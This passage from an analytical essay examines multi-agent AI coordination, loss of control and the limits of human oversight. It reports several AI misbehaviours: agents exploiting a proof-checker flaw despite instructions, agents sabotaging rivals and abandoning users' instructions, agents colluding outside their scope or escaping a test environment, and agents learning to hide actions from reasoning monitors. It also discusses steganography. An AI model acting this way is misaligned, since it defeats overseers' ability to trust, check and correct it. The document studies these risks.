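*Information decomposition* separates these two kinds of behaviour. It measures how much any one agent's choices reveal about the group's result, and how much can be learned only from the choices of several agents together. With the identical agents, one agent's number reveals all the others, so a second adds nothing, which is called redundancy. If some agents compensate for others, their numbers together contain information that no single agent's numbers do, which is called synergy.

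Synergy can also appear by chance, so Riedl compares the real records with scrambled ones. One method mixes up which agent made which proposal. Another shifts each agent's sequence in time relative to the others, which preserves the agent's own habits but breaks any connection with what the rest were doing at that moment. If the scrambled records score as highly as the real ones, there is no evidence of coordination. Riedl also tests whether each agent behaves in a consistent way that distinguishes it from the others.

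Groups in Riedl's experiments did better only when the agents behaved differently from one another but worked towards the same result, according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Telling agents to think about what the others might do made the group's behaviour more stable. The information decomposition test suits tasks in which every action is a number. A conversation about a delivery slot would first have to be converted into countable data, and the result might depend on how that was done.

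### How agents divide work

The clearest benefit of coordination in Anthropic's experiments came from a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Forty-five agents received identical instructions and a shared forum. They built their own tools and came to specialise in different types of flaw, although nobody had assigned them roles. They found 266 flaws when running the Mythos Preview model, while agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21.

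The gap is less impressive than it looks because the group used about four times as much computing, measured by the text its agents processed, and about half of its finds were outside the core directories that Anthropic had told the separate agents to focus on. Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient in the places both searched. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group's main advantage was that it searched in different places.

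Agents can easily divide the work of finding flaws, because a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil another's work. Writing a large program is harder to divide. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of often conflicting changes to the shared code and completed few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed their changes. All the games were bad, and giving one agent the title of chief executive made little difference.

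Groups can also fail to use what their members know. In another test, four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Anthropic notes that human groups make the same mistake of discussing what everyone already knows.

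Anthropic also tested what happens when agents' instructions conflict. It gave three agents the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models tested began sabotaging the other agents' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs still ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see whose version performed best, and the losers conceded. This outcome was peaceful and perhaps sensible, but the losing agents had abandoned their users' instructions under an arrangement they had negotiated themselves.

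### The shortcut and the objectors

In September 2026 Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical problems, some of them unsolved. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives a detailed account. All the agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and had instructions not to cheat. They could post on a public board, send one another private messages, and read a shared library that automatically included every accepted solution. They could also send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read these as they arrived.

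After 57 minutes the group had solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw that made the automatic checker accept worthless proofs. The agent's submission went into the library, where other agents could read it, and agents later also spread the method through private messages. Within 27 minutes the checker had accepted solutions to the remaining 34 problems.

The researchers sorted the agents by what they wrote and did.

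| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the shortcut despite their instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working without noticing it |

The agents that switched to cheating show how a group can change what its members do. Solved problems disappeared from the list, so an honest agent could lose a problem to a rival that had done far less work. Agents also saw that the checker was accepting fake proofs, and some concluded that the warning against cheating was a bluff. As in the convention experiments, each agent responded to a record of what others had done, but here the record also showed that cheating worked.

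The objectors used the same channels. One agent reported the flaw, asked the organisers to disqualify the cheats, and wrote in its research journal that it would stop work until they restored fair conditions. Another denounced the competition on the public board. Several objectors proposed repairs to the checker, as did some agents that had used the shortcut. None of this stopped the shortcut from spreading, because the agents had no way to dispute a solution or remove one from the library.

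All 100 agents shared a model and a rule against cheating, yet they behaved very differently. A shared model therefore doesn't guarantee uniform behaviour once agents have read different messages and worked on different problems. The percentages may not be typical, because they come from one case study in which the problems ran out so quickly that 62 agents never faced the choice.

### The case for open channels

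The DeepMind researchers argue against trying to make agents safe by banning all communication between them. In passages that The Indian Express quotes, they say that agents without legitimate channels will be more inclined to create ones that nobody monitors. They recommend channels that are useful enough to attract agents and that people can read and audit. They also want rules for resolving disputes, with penalties that increase for repeated offences, and some role for the agents in making and enforcing those rules.

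The worry about unmonitored channels has some basis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents that agents under test communicated and acted together outside their permitted scope. Whether open channels would prevent this is a separate question, which could be tested by giving similar tasks to groups with and without an official forum and counting how many set up their own. Agents might still use the official forum for most of their work and another channel for the rest.

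The case study shows a drawback of open channels, because the shortcut spread through the shared library. The library also let the objectors, and later the researchers, see the shortcut. But a record is of limited use if nobody reads it in time, and here everything happened in under half an hour. The researchers acknowledge that the agents' attempts to enforce rules were not enough without proper institutions to support them.

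If agents can punish one another and tend to follow the majority, a group might penalise an agent that is right. In Anthropic's hiring test, most groups failed to act on facts that only one member had, and a penalty for disagreeing would hardly have helped. An agent's objection could instead trigger a pause until a person reviews it, though this depends on having people available.

### Secret languages

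Stories about agents that invent a secret language usually go back to a 2017 experiment at Facebook, where researchers trained two programs to bargain over objects such as hats and balls. When both learned by negotiating with each other, their English turned into strings of repeated words, because the training rewarded good deals but not readable English. The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training. Some newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the programs down in alarm.

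In GibberLink, a demonstration that spread widely online in 2025, two voice assistants on a phone call detect that they are both machines and switch from speech to electronic chirps. Two developers at a hackathon had programmed them to do this, so the agents did not invent any of it. The chirps carry ordinary text, which anyone can decode with the same free software.

Neither case shows agents creating a language to hide something, but the Facebook experiment does show that wording can drift when training rewards only the result. Reid and colleagues list communication that drifts beyond human understanding among the failures that can occur between agents. They also mention steganography, hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. That would be harder to spot than chirping because a person checking the messages would see nothing odd.

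By contrast, the agents in the DeepMind study wrote about the shortcut in plain English. Plain words can still mislead outsiders if a group gives them its own meaning. Suppose several delivery agents start writing "front door" for any parcel left with a neighbour, because one did so once and the others copied it. A customer who read the record would look for her parcel in the wrong place.

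## Why unwatched coordination can be a loss of control even when it does no harm

When the address of Amazon's database disappeared, Amazon's customers could say exactly what they had lost. The owner of the invented household can't name a loss, because she came home to a warm house and a charged car and had saved a little money. If she still lost control of something that Thursday, control has to mean more than getting good results.

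### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that somebody wants. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun would rise whatever anyone did. A lottery winner didn't control the outcome, because she couldn't have relied on winning. The reliability required depends on the goal, and Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide it. An engineer might accept equipment that works 95% of the time, but that would be too unreliable for a front door lock.

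Defined this way, control is about what people can get done rather than their power over machines. A farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry. Chin and colleagues use "system" to mean whatever someone relies on to reach a goal, whether or not anybody designed it. The community of mathematicians, for example, keeps producing new theorems without a master plan. So the owner hasn't lost control merely because nobody planned how her four services fit together.

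Control also belongs to a particular person and concerns a particular goal. If a delivery driver steals his truck and its cargo, he is in control of the truck, but his employer has lost control of the deliveries. Whether a household has lost control therefore depends on whose goal is at stake and what that goal is.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control.

| Requirement | What it involves | An example of failure |
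|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Choosing attainable goals and replacing those that stop making sense | A tourist stuck in traffic refuses to change route and misses the flight |
| A working control loop | Sensing the situation, deciding, intervening, then sensing again | A driver without his glasses doesn't see a child run into the road |
| Enough capacity | Meeting whatever disturbances arise, in time | A heater is too weak for a blizzard |
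| Aligned sub-goals | Parts that don't work against one another or against the whole | A chef and an assistant each salt the same dish |

Capacity, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, involves speed and number as well as strength. A powerful heater will still fail if its thermostat takes only one reading a day, or if somebody has set the heater never to run at full power. A company that can handle any one complaint may not be able to handle a thousand at once.

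Chin and colleagues treat the case of the two booksellers from 2011 as a failure of alignment. Amazon wants its marketplace to sell books, but the two sellers' pricing rules together made a sale impossible. However, Chin and colleagues leave a proper analysis of interacting agents to later work, so applying their requirements to four services in a house extends their theory.

### Losing control without harm

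On this definition, people lose control all the time, often without harm. A patient in a coma can't set goals but may come to no harm. A thermostat can break without anyone being harmed. Someone who skids on a wet road may recover and arrive safely.

Control can also fail at one level and hold at another. If the iceberg had opened only four of the Titanic's watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those four but could probably have sailed on to New York. It opened five, and the ship sank. Some survivors still reached America, though late and without their luggage. They had lost control of almost everything about the journey except its most important goals.

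Sometimes people keep control at one level by giving it up at another. A shepherd with a good dog can move a whole flock without directing any single sheep. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci describes a "control paradox", in which more control in one area tends to mean less in another. For example, a manager who dictates every step to skilled staff may end up with a worse solution than one who leaves them alone.

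Because a loss of control can occur without harm, the phrase is much less alarming than it sounds. It covers both a missed train and a sunken liner, so it doesn't indicate how worried to be, but it is useful for working out what failed and for whom.

### A narrower meaning

Most writing on AI safety reserves the phrase "loss of control" for more dramatic cases. Somani and colleagues (2025), whom Chin and colleagues quote, apply it to situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Other researchers write about AI systems that operate outside human control or actively undermine it.

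This narrower meaning fits the agents that left OpenAI's test environment in 2026 and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an essay in Social Europe, the agents had found ways to communicate through shared infrastructure during the tests, and around 1,200 eventually took part. Nothing like this happened in the household, because every service did only what it was allowed to do.

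The narrow definition is useful because it picks out emergencies and gives developers something to test for, such as whether a model tries to get past its restrictions. But it leaves out cases in which every program stays within its limits and people still can't get what they need. Chin and colleagues mention the courts, where AI has made fake evidence easy to produce but it is still hard to check. If enough fake evidence arrives, judges can lose control of their caseload even though no program has gained control of the court. The household example, if it counts as a loss of control at all, is of this kind.

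### The same evening with a guest

Suppose the owner's father is staying with her that Thursday and is home alone. He feels the cold and would like dinner, so she now wants the house to be warm from six o'clock and to have food in it.

The services run as before, so the heating starts at half past seven and the groceries come after nine. Every product works as its maker intended, but the father sits in a cold house with no dinner. None of the four services reads any data that would reveal a guest. Chin and colleagues call this type of cause an "articulation failure", because nobody has stated the goal where the other parts of the system could use it.

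How serious this is depends on what the owner can do about it. In the table, "stop" means switching off the automatic services and controlling the house herself from her phone.

| What the owner can do | What happens that evening |
|---|---|
| See, stop and change the arrangement | At lunchtime she looks at one screen with the whole evening's plan, adds a guest, and the services replan |
| See and stop it | She sees the plan, switches everything off, then starts the heating, orders dinner and charges the car herself |
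| See it only | She knows he'll be cold and can only tell him to find a jumper |
| Stop it only | She finds out when he rings at seven, then takes over by hand |
| None of these | He is cold until the heating takes effect, and neither of them knows why |

The owner in the top row meets all four requirements even if she hardly ever looks at the screen. An owner can therefore leave a system unwatched without losing control of it. Many people ignore their boilers, for example, but would know what to do if the house got cold.

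In the second row she gets what she wants, but only by giving up everything the services do for her. She lacks capacity because her one way to intervene is too crude for a small problem. If she can see what the services are doing but do nothing else, the control loop breaks at intervention. If she can stop them but not see what they are doing, it breaks at sensing, and the off switch helps only after something has gone wrong. According to the essay in Social Europe, the same is true of AI in general, where control is the capacity to understand, intervene and change direction, not the existence of a kill switch. In the bottom row she can still wish for a warm house at six, but it is no longer a goal she can plausibly attain, so even goal-setting has suffered.

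The original household falls between these cases, because the owner can override each product but can't see or adjust the combined result in one place. She controlled whether the house was warm and the car was charged, as far as anyone can tell from one evening, but not how the services fitted together. It is fair to call this a loss, because she could have chosen the order when she used to switch on the heating and plug in the car by hand.

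She had no wish to choose the order that Thursday, so whether she lost anything depends on whether control covers only the goals a person has now or also those she may have later. Chin and colleagues include the ability to reset goals, so later goals count. Her father's visit shows why they should. The services behaved the same way on both evenings, and only her goals had changed.

### A thousand good nights

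One reason for concern is that good results may be partly luck. Even a record of 1,000 nights without a problem is weaker evidence against this than it seems.

Let p be the probability that the services combine badly on any given night, and assume that the nights are similar and independent. The probability of n good nights in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

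(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system runs for n nights without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at 3/n. For 1,000 nights, the limit is 0.3% a night, or about 1.1 failures a year, so nearly three years without a failure are still compatible with one failure a year. To lower the limit to one failure in ten years, the owner would need about 11,000 nights without a failure, which would take her thirty years.

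The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, and nobody can tell which from the record alone. A bad evening may also mean only a cold living room, in which case one a year hardly matters.

Both assumptions are generous, however. The nights are similar only as long as the services stay the same. If one of the four companies changed its software last month in a way that affects the others, only the 30 nights since then are directly relevant, and the limit for 30 nights is 9.5% a night. The nights are also not independent, since one cold spell can produce ten evenings that are practically the same. And if none of the thousand nights included a guest, they provide no evidence about nights with guests.

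The best objection to calling unwatched coordination a loss of control is that people already depend on a great deal of it. Shops have bread even though no official plans how much a city will need. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices let people coordinate by using knowledge that no single planner could collect. An overseer might make the bread supply worse. Professions, languages and scientific fields also stay coordinated without anyone in charge, and people don't usually call that a loss of control.

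This shows that coordination can be reliable without a supervisor. But people have a better reason to trust the bread supply than its track record. Customers notice when a baker runs out and can go to another shop, which gives the baker a reason to bake more the next morning. If the household services waste £3 of electricity a week between them, the owner probably won't notice, and none of the four companies will lose a customer. Markets can also lose this pressure to correct mistakes. Drivers can't escape high petrol prices by going to the other station in town if its software has learned to keep prices high too.

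It matters whether mistakes get corrected, but this doesn't have to be done by a person watching. Knowing how a service works can also be more useful than a long track record. An engineer who checks that the charger can never overload the main fuse knows that it won't do so on future nights, including those with guests.

### Depending on what one can't redirect

Even if the engineer checks everything and the services turn out to be extremely reliable, some philosophers would object that the owner depends on a process she can neither notice nor redirect.

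Part of this objection comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and diplomats demanded "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions. A system must respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. On an ordinary evening the household's services seem to meet the first condition, but they failed to respond to the father's presence, which the owner would have considered a good reason to turn on the heating. The second condition is harder to meet, because engineers at each company understand their own product, but quite possibly nobody understands how the four work together.

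Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that power is never used. In his best-known example, a slave with a kindly master can do as he likes, but only as long as the master stays kind. Pettit calls this condition domination. By analogy, an owner has no say in her evenings if they go well only because what the services do happens to suit her.

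The analogy is weaker than it looks, because Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate anyone. A person or an organisation can be an agent, but a mere system can't, and the interaction between four products is a system with no will. The companies behind the products are agents. The charger company, for example, could send out an update tomorrow that charges the car when it suits the electricity grid, and the owner might have little say. She would then have a complaint in Pettit's sense, but it would be about the power a company keeps over a product after selling it, and it would be just as strong if she owned only the charger. Pettit's argument therefore supports limits on vendors much more than it supports worry about emergent coordination.

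A more practical objection is that the owner bought these services so that she wouldn't have to think about heat pumps. Delegation is one of the main ways people achieve their goals. Chin and colleagues observe that few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but that people are better at lighting fires than their ancestors were because they can buy matches. If the owner had to approve the order in which the car and the heating ran every night, she would spend part of her evening controlling something she doesn't care about.

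Control isn't always good, either. According to Chin and colleagues, Sven Nyholm (2022) points out that self-control is usually valuable but control over other people usually isn't, with slavery the extreme case. He infers that some kinds of control over AI might not be good. Vacek (2023) replied that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. The heat pump has no interests that the owner could violate, but in a shared house, control over the services can become control over the people. A screen that shows every door, lamp and calendar entry would help the owner see what the services are doing, but it would also show her what time her teenage son came home.

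These objections refute the idea that people should control as much as possible. They don't fully resolve the complaint about the household, because people who delegate normally know what they are handing over and can take it back. The owner handed over four tasks, but she never decided to hand over the coordination between them, and she couldn't easily take that back without taking back the tasks too.

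People's ability to take a task back may also weaken with disuse. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which people worked on fractions or reading exercises with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. In the fractions test, they solved 57% of the problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant, and gave up on more of them. A short trial with fractions is only indirect evidence about running a house. Chin and colleagues consider delegation harmless when the helper is reliable and the lost skill seldom matters, and both conditions probably hold for most household automation most of the time.

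### When small delegations add up

A single household loses little control on any view. Some researchers worry more about what happens when millions of people and firms each hand over a little.

The essay in Social Europe describes how people could lose control one step at a time. Agents do narrow tasks well, so people give them more tools. They prove reliable, so people let them run for longer and connect them to other agents. Eventually some agents supervise others, because they work too fast for any person to follow. Each step saves money or time. People keep their formal authority throughout, but it has less and less effect on what happens.

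Andrew Critch (2021) tells a longer story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors and trade more and more with other automated companies, forming what he calls a production web, which people can no longer understand or stop. No company intends this, and none could prevent it alone, because a company that refuses to automate loses its customers to one that does. Critch argues that the process doesn't depend on any particular participant. This is *diffuse causation*, in which many individually reasonable actions together produce an outcome, but no single one is decisive. The 10,000 chargers that start at midnight are a small example, since unplugging any one of them changes almost nothing.

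The law also has trouble when causation is spread across many systems, because courts usually look for someone who acted and a harm that followed from the act. The essay in Social Europe compares rules that assess one AI model at a time with bank regulation before the financial crisis, when supervisors checked individual banks and paid too little attention to how they affected one another.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to whole societies. As Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarise its reasoning in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, people have leverage because economies, governments and cultures have so far needed their work, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI does the work and the thinking, these checks may weaken without anyone abolishing them. The grocery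 agent is a small example. A shopper who notices that prices have gone up and walks out puts pressure on the shop. If her agent does the shopping, only the agent can apply that pressure, and whether it does depends on how somebody else built it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that ordinary safeguards can cope. They expect AI to spread through important parts of the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also argue that the audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limited permissions engineers use in other fields could keep AI under control without a perfectly aligned model or a person approving every action. The shopping figures from late 2026 offer some support for slow adoption, since few shoppers had let an agent buy anything for them.

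Delegation can also be reversed. Klarna, a payments company, said that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The company cut back on hiring, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again. Chin and colleagues draw a sensible rule from such cases, which is to give AI systems more responsibility in small steps and go back a step when results get worse.

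But Klarna was well placed to correct its mistake, because a single management could see its customers' complaints and reverse the policy with one decision. Nobody is in that position in Critch's story, or on a street full of chargers. Safeguards on each company's agents may do little about how the agents behave together unless somebody is responsible for that joint behavior. Slow adoption doesn't rule out a loss of control either, because Kulveit and colleagues fear a gradual loss of influence.

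The main disagreement is over whether people will notice the loss while they still can and want to reverse it. Both sides can point to historical examples. Chin and colleagues mention the ozone layer, where scientists detected the damage, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. No single person or country had caused that problem either, but the damage was measurable and there was a short list of chemicals to ban. Nobody yet has an equally good measure of how much influence people have lost to automated services, and Critch's production web is still a hypothetical scenario.

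### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of risk, including multi-agent risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

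The panel assigned probabilities to five levels of harm over five years. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts made one set of estimates assuming the world carries on as usual and another assuming companies and governments take practical, affordable precautions.

Multi-agent risk wasn't among the five risks that the panel rated most severe, or among the five that experts most often chose when asked for their three greatest concerns. With precautions in place, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for only five. Multi-agent risk wasn't one of those five, so its average lies between 5% and 10%, which is still high for a catastrophe within five years.

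There are good reasons to treat the survey result cautiously. The panellists are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. Earlier research has found that specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme events than the best general forecasters. The threshold also covers harms of very different severity. Interacting trading programs could conceivably lose investors $100 billion in a bad week, which would be terrible but isn't comparable to a million deaths.

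The ratings also measure harm, so a loss of control that hurts nobody would rate as negligible, and the study can't show whether the household's owner lost anything. The study is more relevant to the worry about small delegations, for which the closest category is probably the concentration of power. The panel put the probability of catastrophe from that risk at 18% if the world carries on as usual and 11% with precautions. Saeri and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues when they discuss why some risks stay high even with precautions.

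The panel also rated who should deal with each risk, and for nearly all of them it gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable, and at most moderately responsible. Saeri and colleagues use multi-agent risk as an example of a disagreement that more data wouldn't resolve. People may disagree about whether companies that provide computing power or data should answer for what other people's agents do together, because this depends on how much blame belongs to those who made an outcome possible and how much to those closest to it.

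The written comments are weaker evidence than the ratings, because each is one person's opinion and the panel didn't vote on the wording. One participant wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". This was about AI risks in general, but it describes the household's owner fairly well, since she can't make four companies share their data.

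## What human supervisors can see, check and stop

The household's owner can't see how her services affect one another, partly because four companies hold the records. A firm that runs all its own agents can read every log and switch off any agent, so supervision is much more likely to work there.

A hypothetical garden-furniture shop has two agents. The pricing agent discounts whatever the warehouse has too much of, and the purchasing agent orders more of whatever sells fast. In March the warehouse has too many folding chairs, so the pricing agent takes 20% off. The chairs sell quickly, and the purchasing agent orders 500 more. When they arrive there are too many chairs again, and the pricing agent cuts the price further. By June the shop is selling hundreds of chairs a week at a loss.

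The manager reads both agents' logs every day. On Monday the pricing agent discounted an overstocked product, and on Thursday the purchasing agent reordered a popular one. Each agent did what she bought it to do, so she could check every action for three months and find none to reject.

### Why a careful reviewer can miss the pattern

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why people may struggle to work out which agent caused an outcome. The record may be incomplete or split across several agents' logs. It may be complete, but the decisive step may be buried among thousands of others. Or there may be no decisive step, as with the chairs, because many agents' actions together caused the outcome. Better record-keeping helps with missing entries and buried steps. When there is no decisive step, an investigator can only attribute the outcome to all the agents involved.

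Many people don't keep records of their agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents, and only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

Testing can miss the pattern too. Before using the agents, the shop probably tested each one separately, checking the pricing agent's discounts on a list of stock levels and the purchasing agent's orders on a sales history. Both would have passed, because discounts didn't lead to orders in either test. Reid and colleagues recommend running the agents together for many rounds in a closed copy of their working environment, starting with a few agents and a narrow choice of actions. They also suggest deliberately delaying replies or corrupting messages to see whether errors spread. Catching the problem with the chairs would take much more work than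 testing each agent separately, because the test would need simulated customers who respond to discounts and would have to cover several months of trading.

People sometimes see a joint mistake and still fail to correct it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, where agents have their own computers and share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, running OpenAI's o3 model, referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file named like a mailing-list export. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list, and stopped only when somebody intervened. A label showing who had created the file, and from what, would have made it easier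 to tell from a real export.

Supervisors can also read the reasoning that language-model agents write as they work. This is one of the best tools available, but the written reasoning doesn't always match what the agent does. Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring can make the reasoning less reliable. If developers train agents to avoid whatever a monitor objects to, the agents may learn to do it anyway without writing about it. Reid and colleagues therefore advise against using monitors' scores in training.

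### Twelve hundred actions an hour

Suppose the shop expands until it has 40 agents, each taking 30 actions an hour:

40 × 30 = 1,200 actions an hour

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check

3,600 ÷ 30 = 120 actions an hour

Reviewing every action would therefore take ten people working without breaks. A single reviewer would have to check each action in three seconds to keep up. This is *oversight saturation*, which occurs when agents act faster or in greater numbers than their human reviewers can examine.

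Hiring ten reviewers might make the problem with the chairs harder to spot. If the shop shares out the actions at random, there is only a one in ten chance that a discount and the order it led to will reach the same person. The chance that one person will see all three actions in a chain of three is one in a hundred. The shop could give each reviewer all the actions for certain products, which would keep the actions on the chairs together, but then nobody would see when products assigned to different reviewers compete for the same warehouse space.

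A reviewer who falls behind can always click "approve" faster, so nothing visibly breaks. Reid and colleagues point out that reviewers can therefore stay overloaded for a long time before a failure reveals it.

### What automation does to attention

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why it is hard to supervise an automated industrial plant. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including watching for failures. But research on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even a motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the operator can hardly check its decisions as they happen.

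Later experiments measured *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other information shows it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had an aid that alerted them to events on their instruments. When the aid missed an event, these students noticed it about 59% of the time, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

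Experts do better than students, but they also make more mistakes when an automated system gives them a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

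Explanations meant to help people supervise a system can backfire, according to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research across several professions. Long explanations take effort to read, so an overloaded doctor may fall back on shortcuts and trust the system more than she should.

Many laws and policies rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. Green would instead require an agency to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works before using either. He was writing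 about governments, but a shop could reasonably ask for the same evidence from a supplier who says "a human approves everything".

### How often people approve, interrupt or stop looking

The most detailed recent data come from coding agents, which write and run software for their users. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that these requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

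Anthropic has published usage figures in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *SWE-chat* (2026) provides comparable figures from coding sessions collected outside the company. In the table, a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

| What users do | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a permission request | 97% of requests | Anthropic, August 2026 |
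| Reject a plan the agent proposes | 39% of plans | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Start with permission requests switched off | 25% of interactive sessions | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Approve everything automatically | About 20% of sessions for new users, over 40% for experienced ones | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Interrupt the agent | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Anthropic, February 2026 |
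| Interrupt the agent | 3.5% to 5.2% of turns | *SWE-chat* |
| Object to what the agent has done | After about 46% of prompts | *SWE-chat* |

Experienced users rely more on automatic approval but also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interrupting more often doesn't mean they step in at the right moments. Most interruptions also seem to be meant to keep the work on track. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

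The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. To find out whether reviewers notice dangerous requests, someone has to plant some among the real ones.

Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

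At least for this type of danger, adding an ordinary human reviewer to a good automatic check achieved very little. The testers rejected only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

There are good reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Anthropic sells the product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work might be more careful. A full comparison would also count each side's false alarms, since a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. But more motivated reviewers would probably have to do several times better to close the gap.

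In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without a close look, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The survey relies on volunteers' own accounts, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general.

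### Losing the skill to take over

Bainbridge's second concern was that operators who only watch an automated system get no practice at running it, a problem that takes longer to appear. They still have to take over when the automation fails, and failures tend to happen in unusual conditions that require more skill than normal running. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

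Medicine provides some evidence that skills fade this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods instead of running an experiment, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

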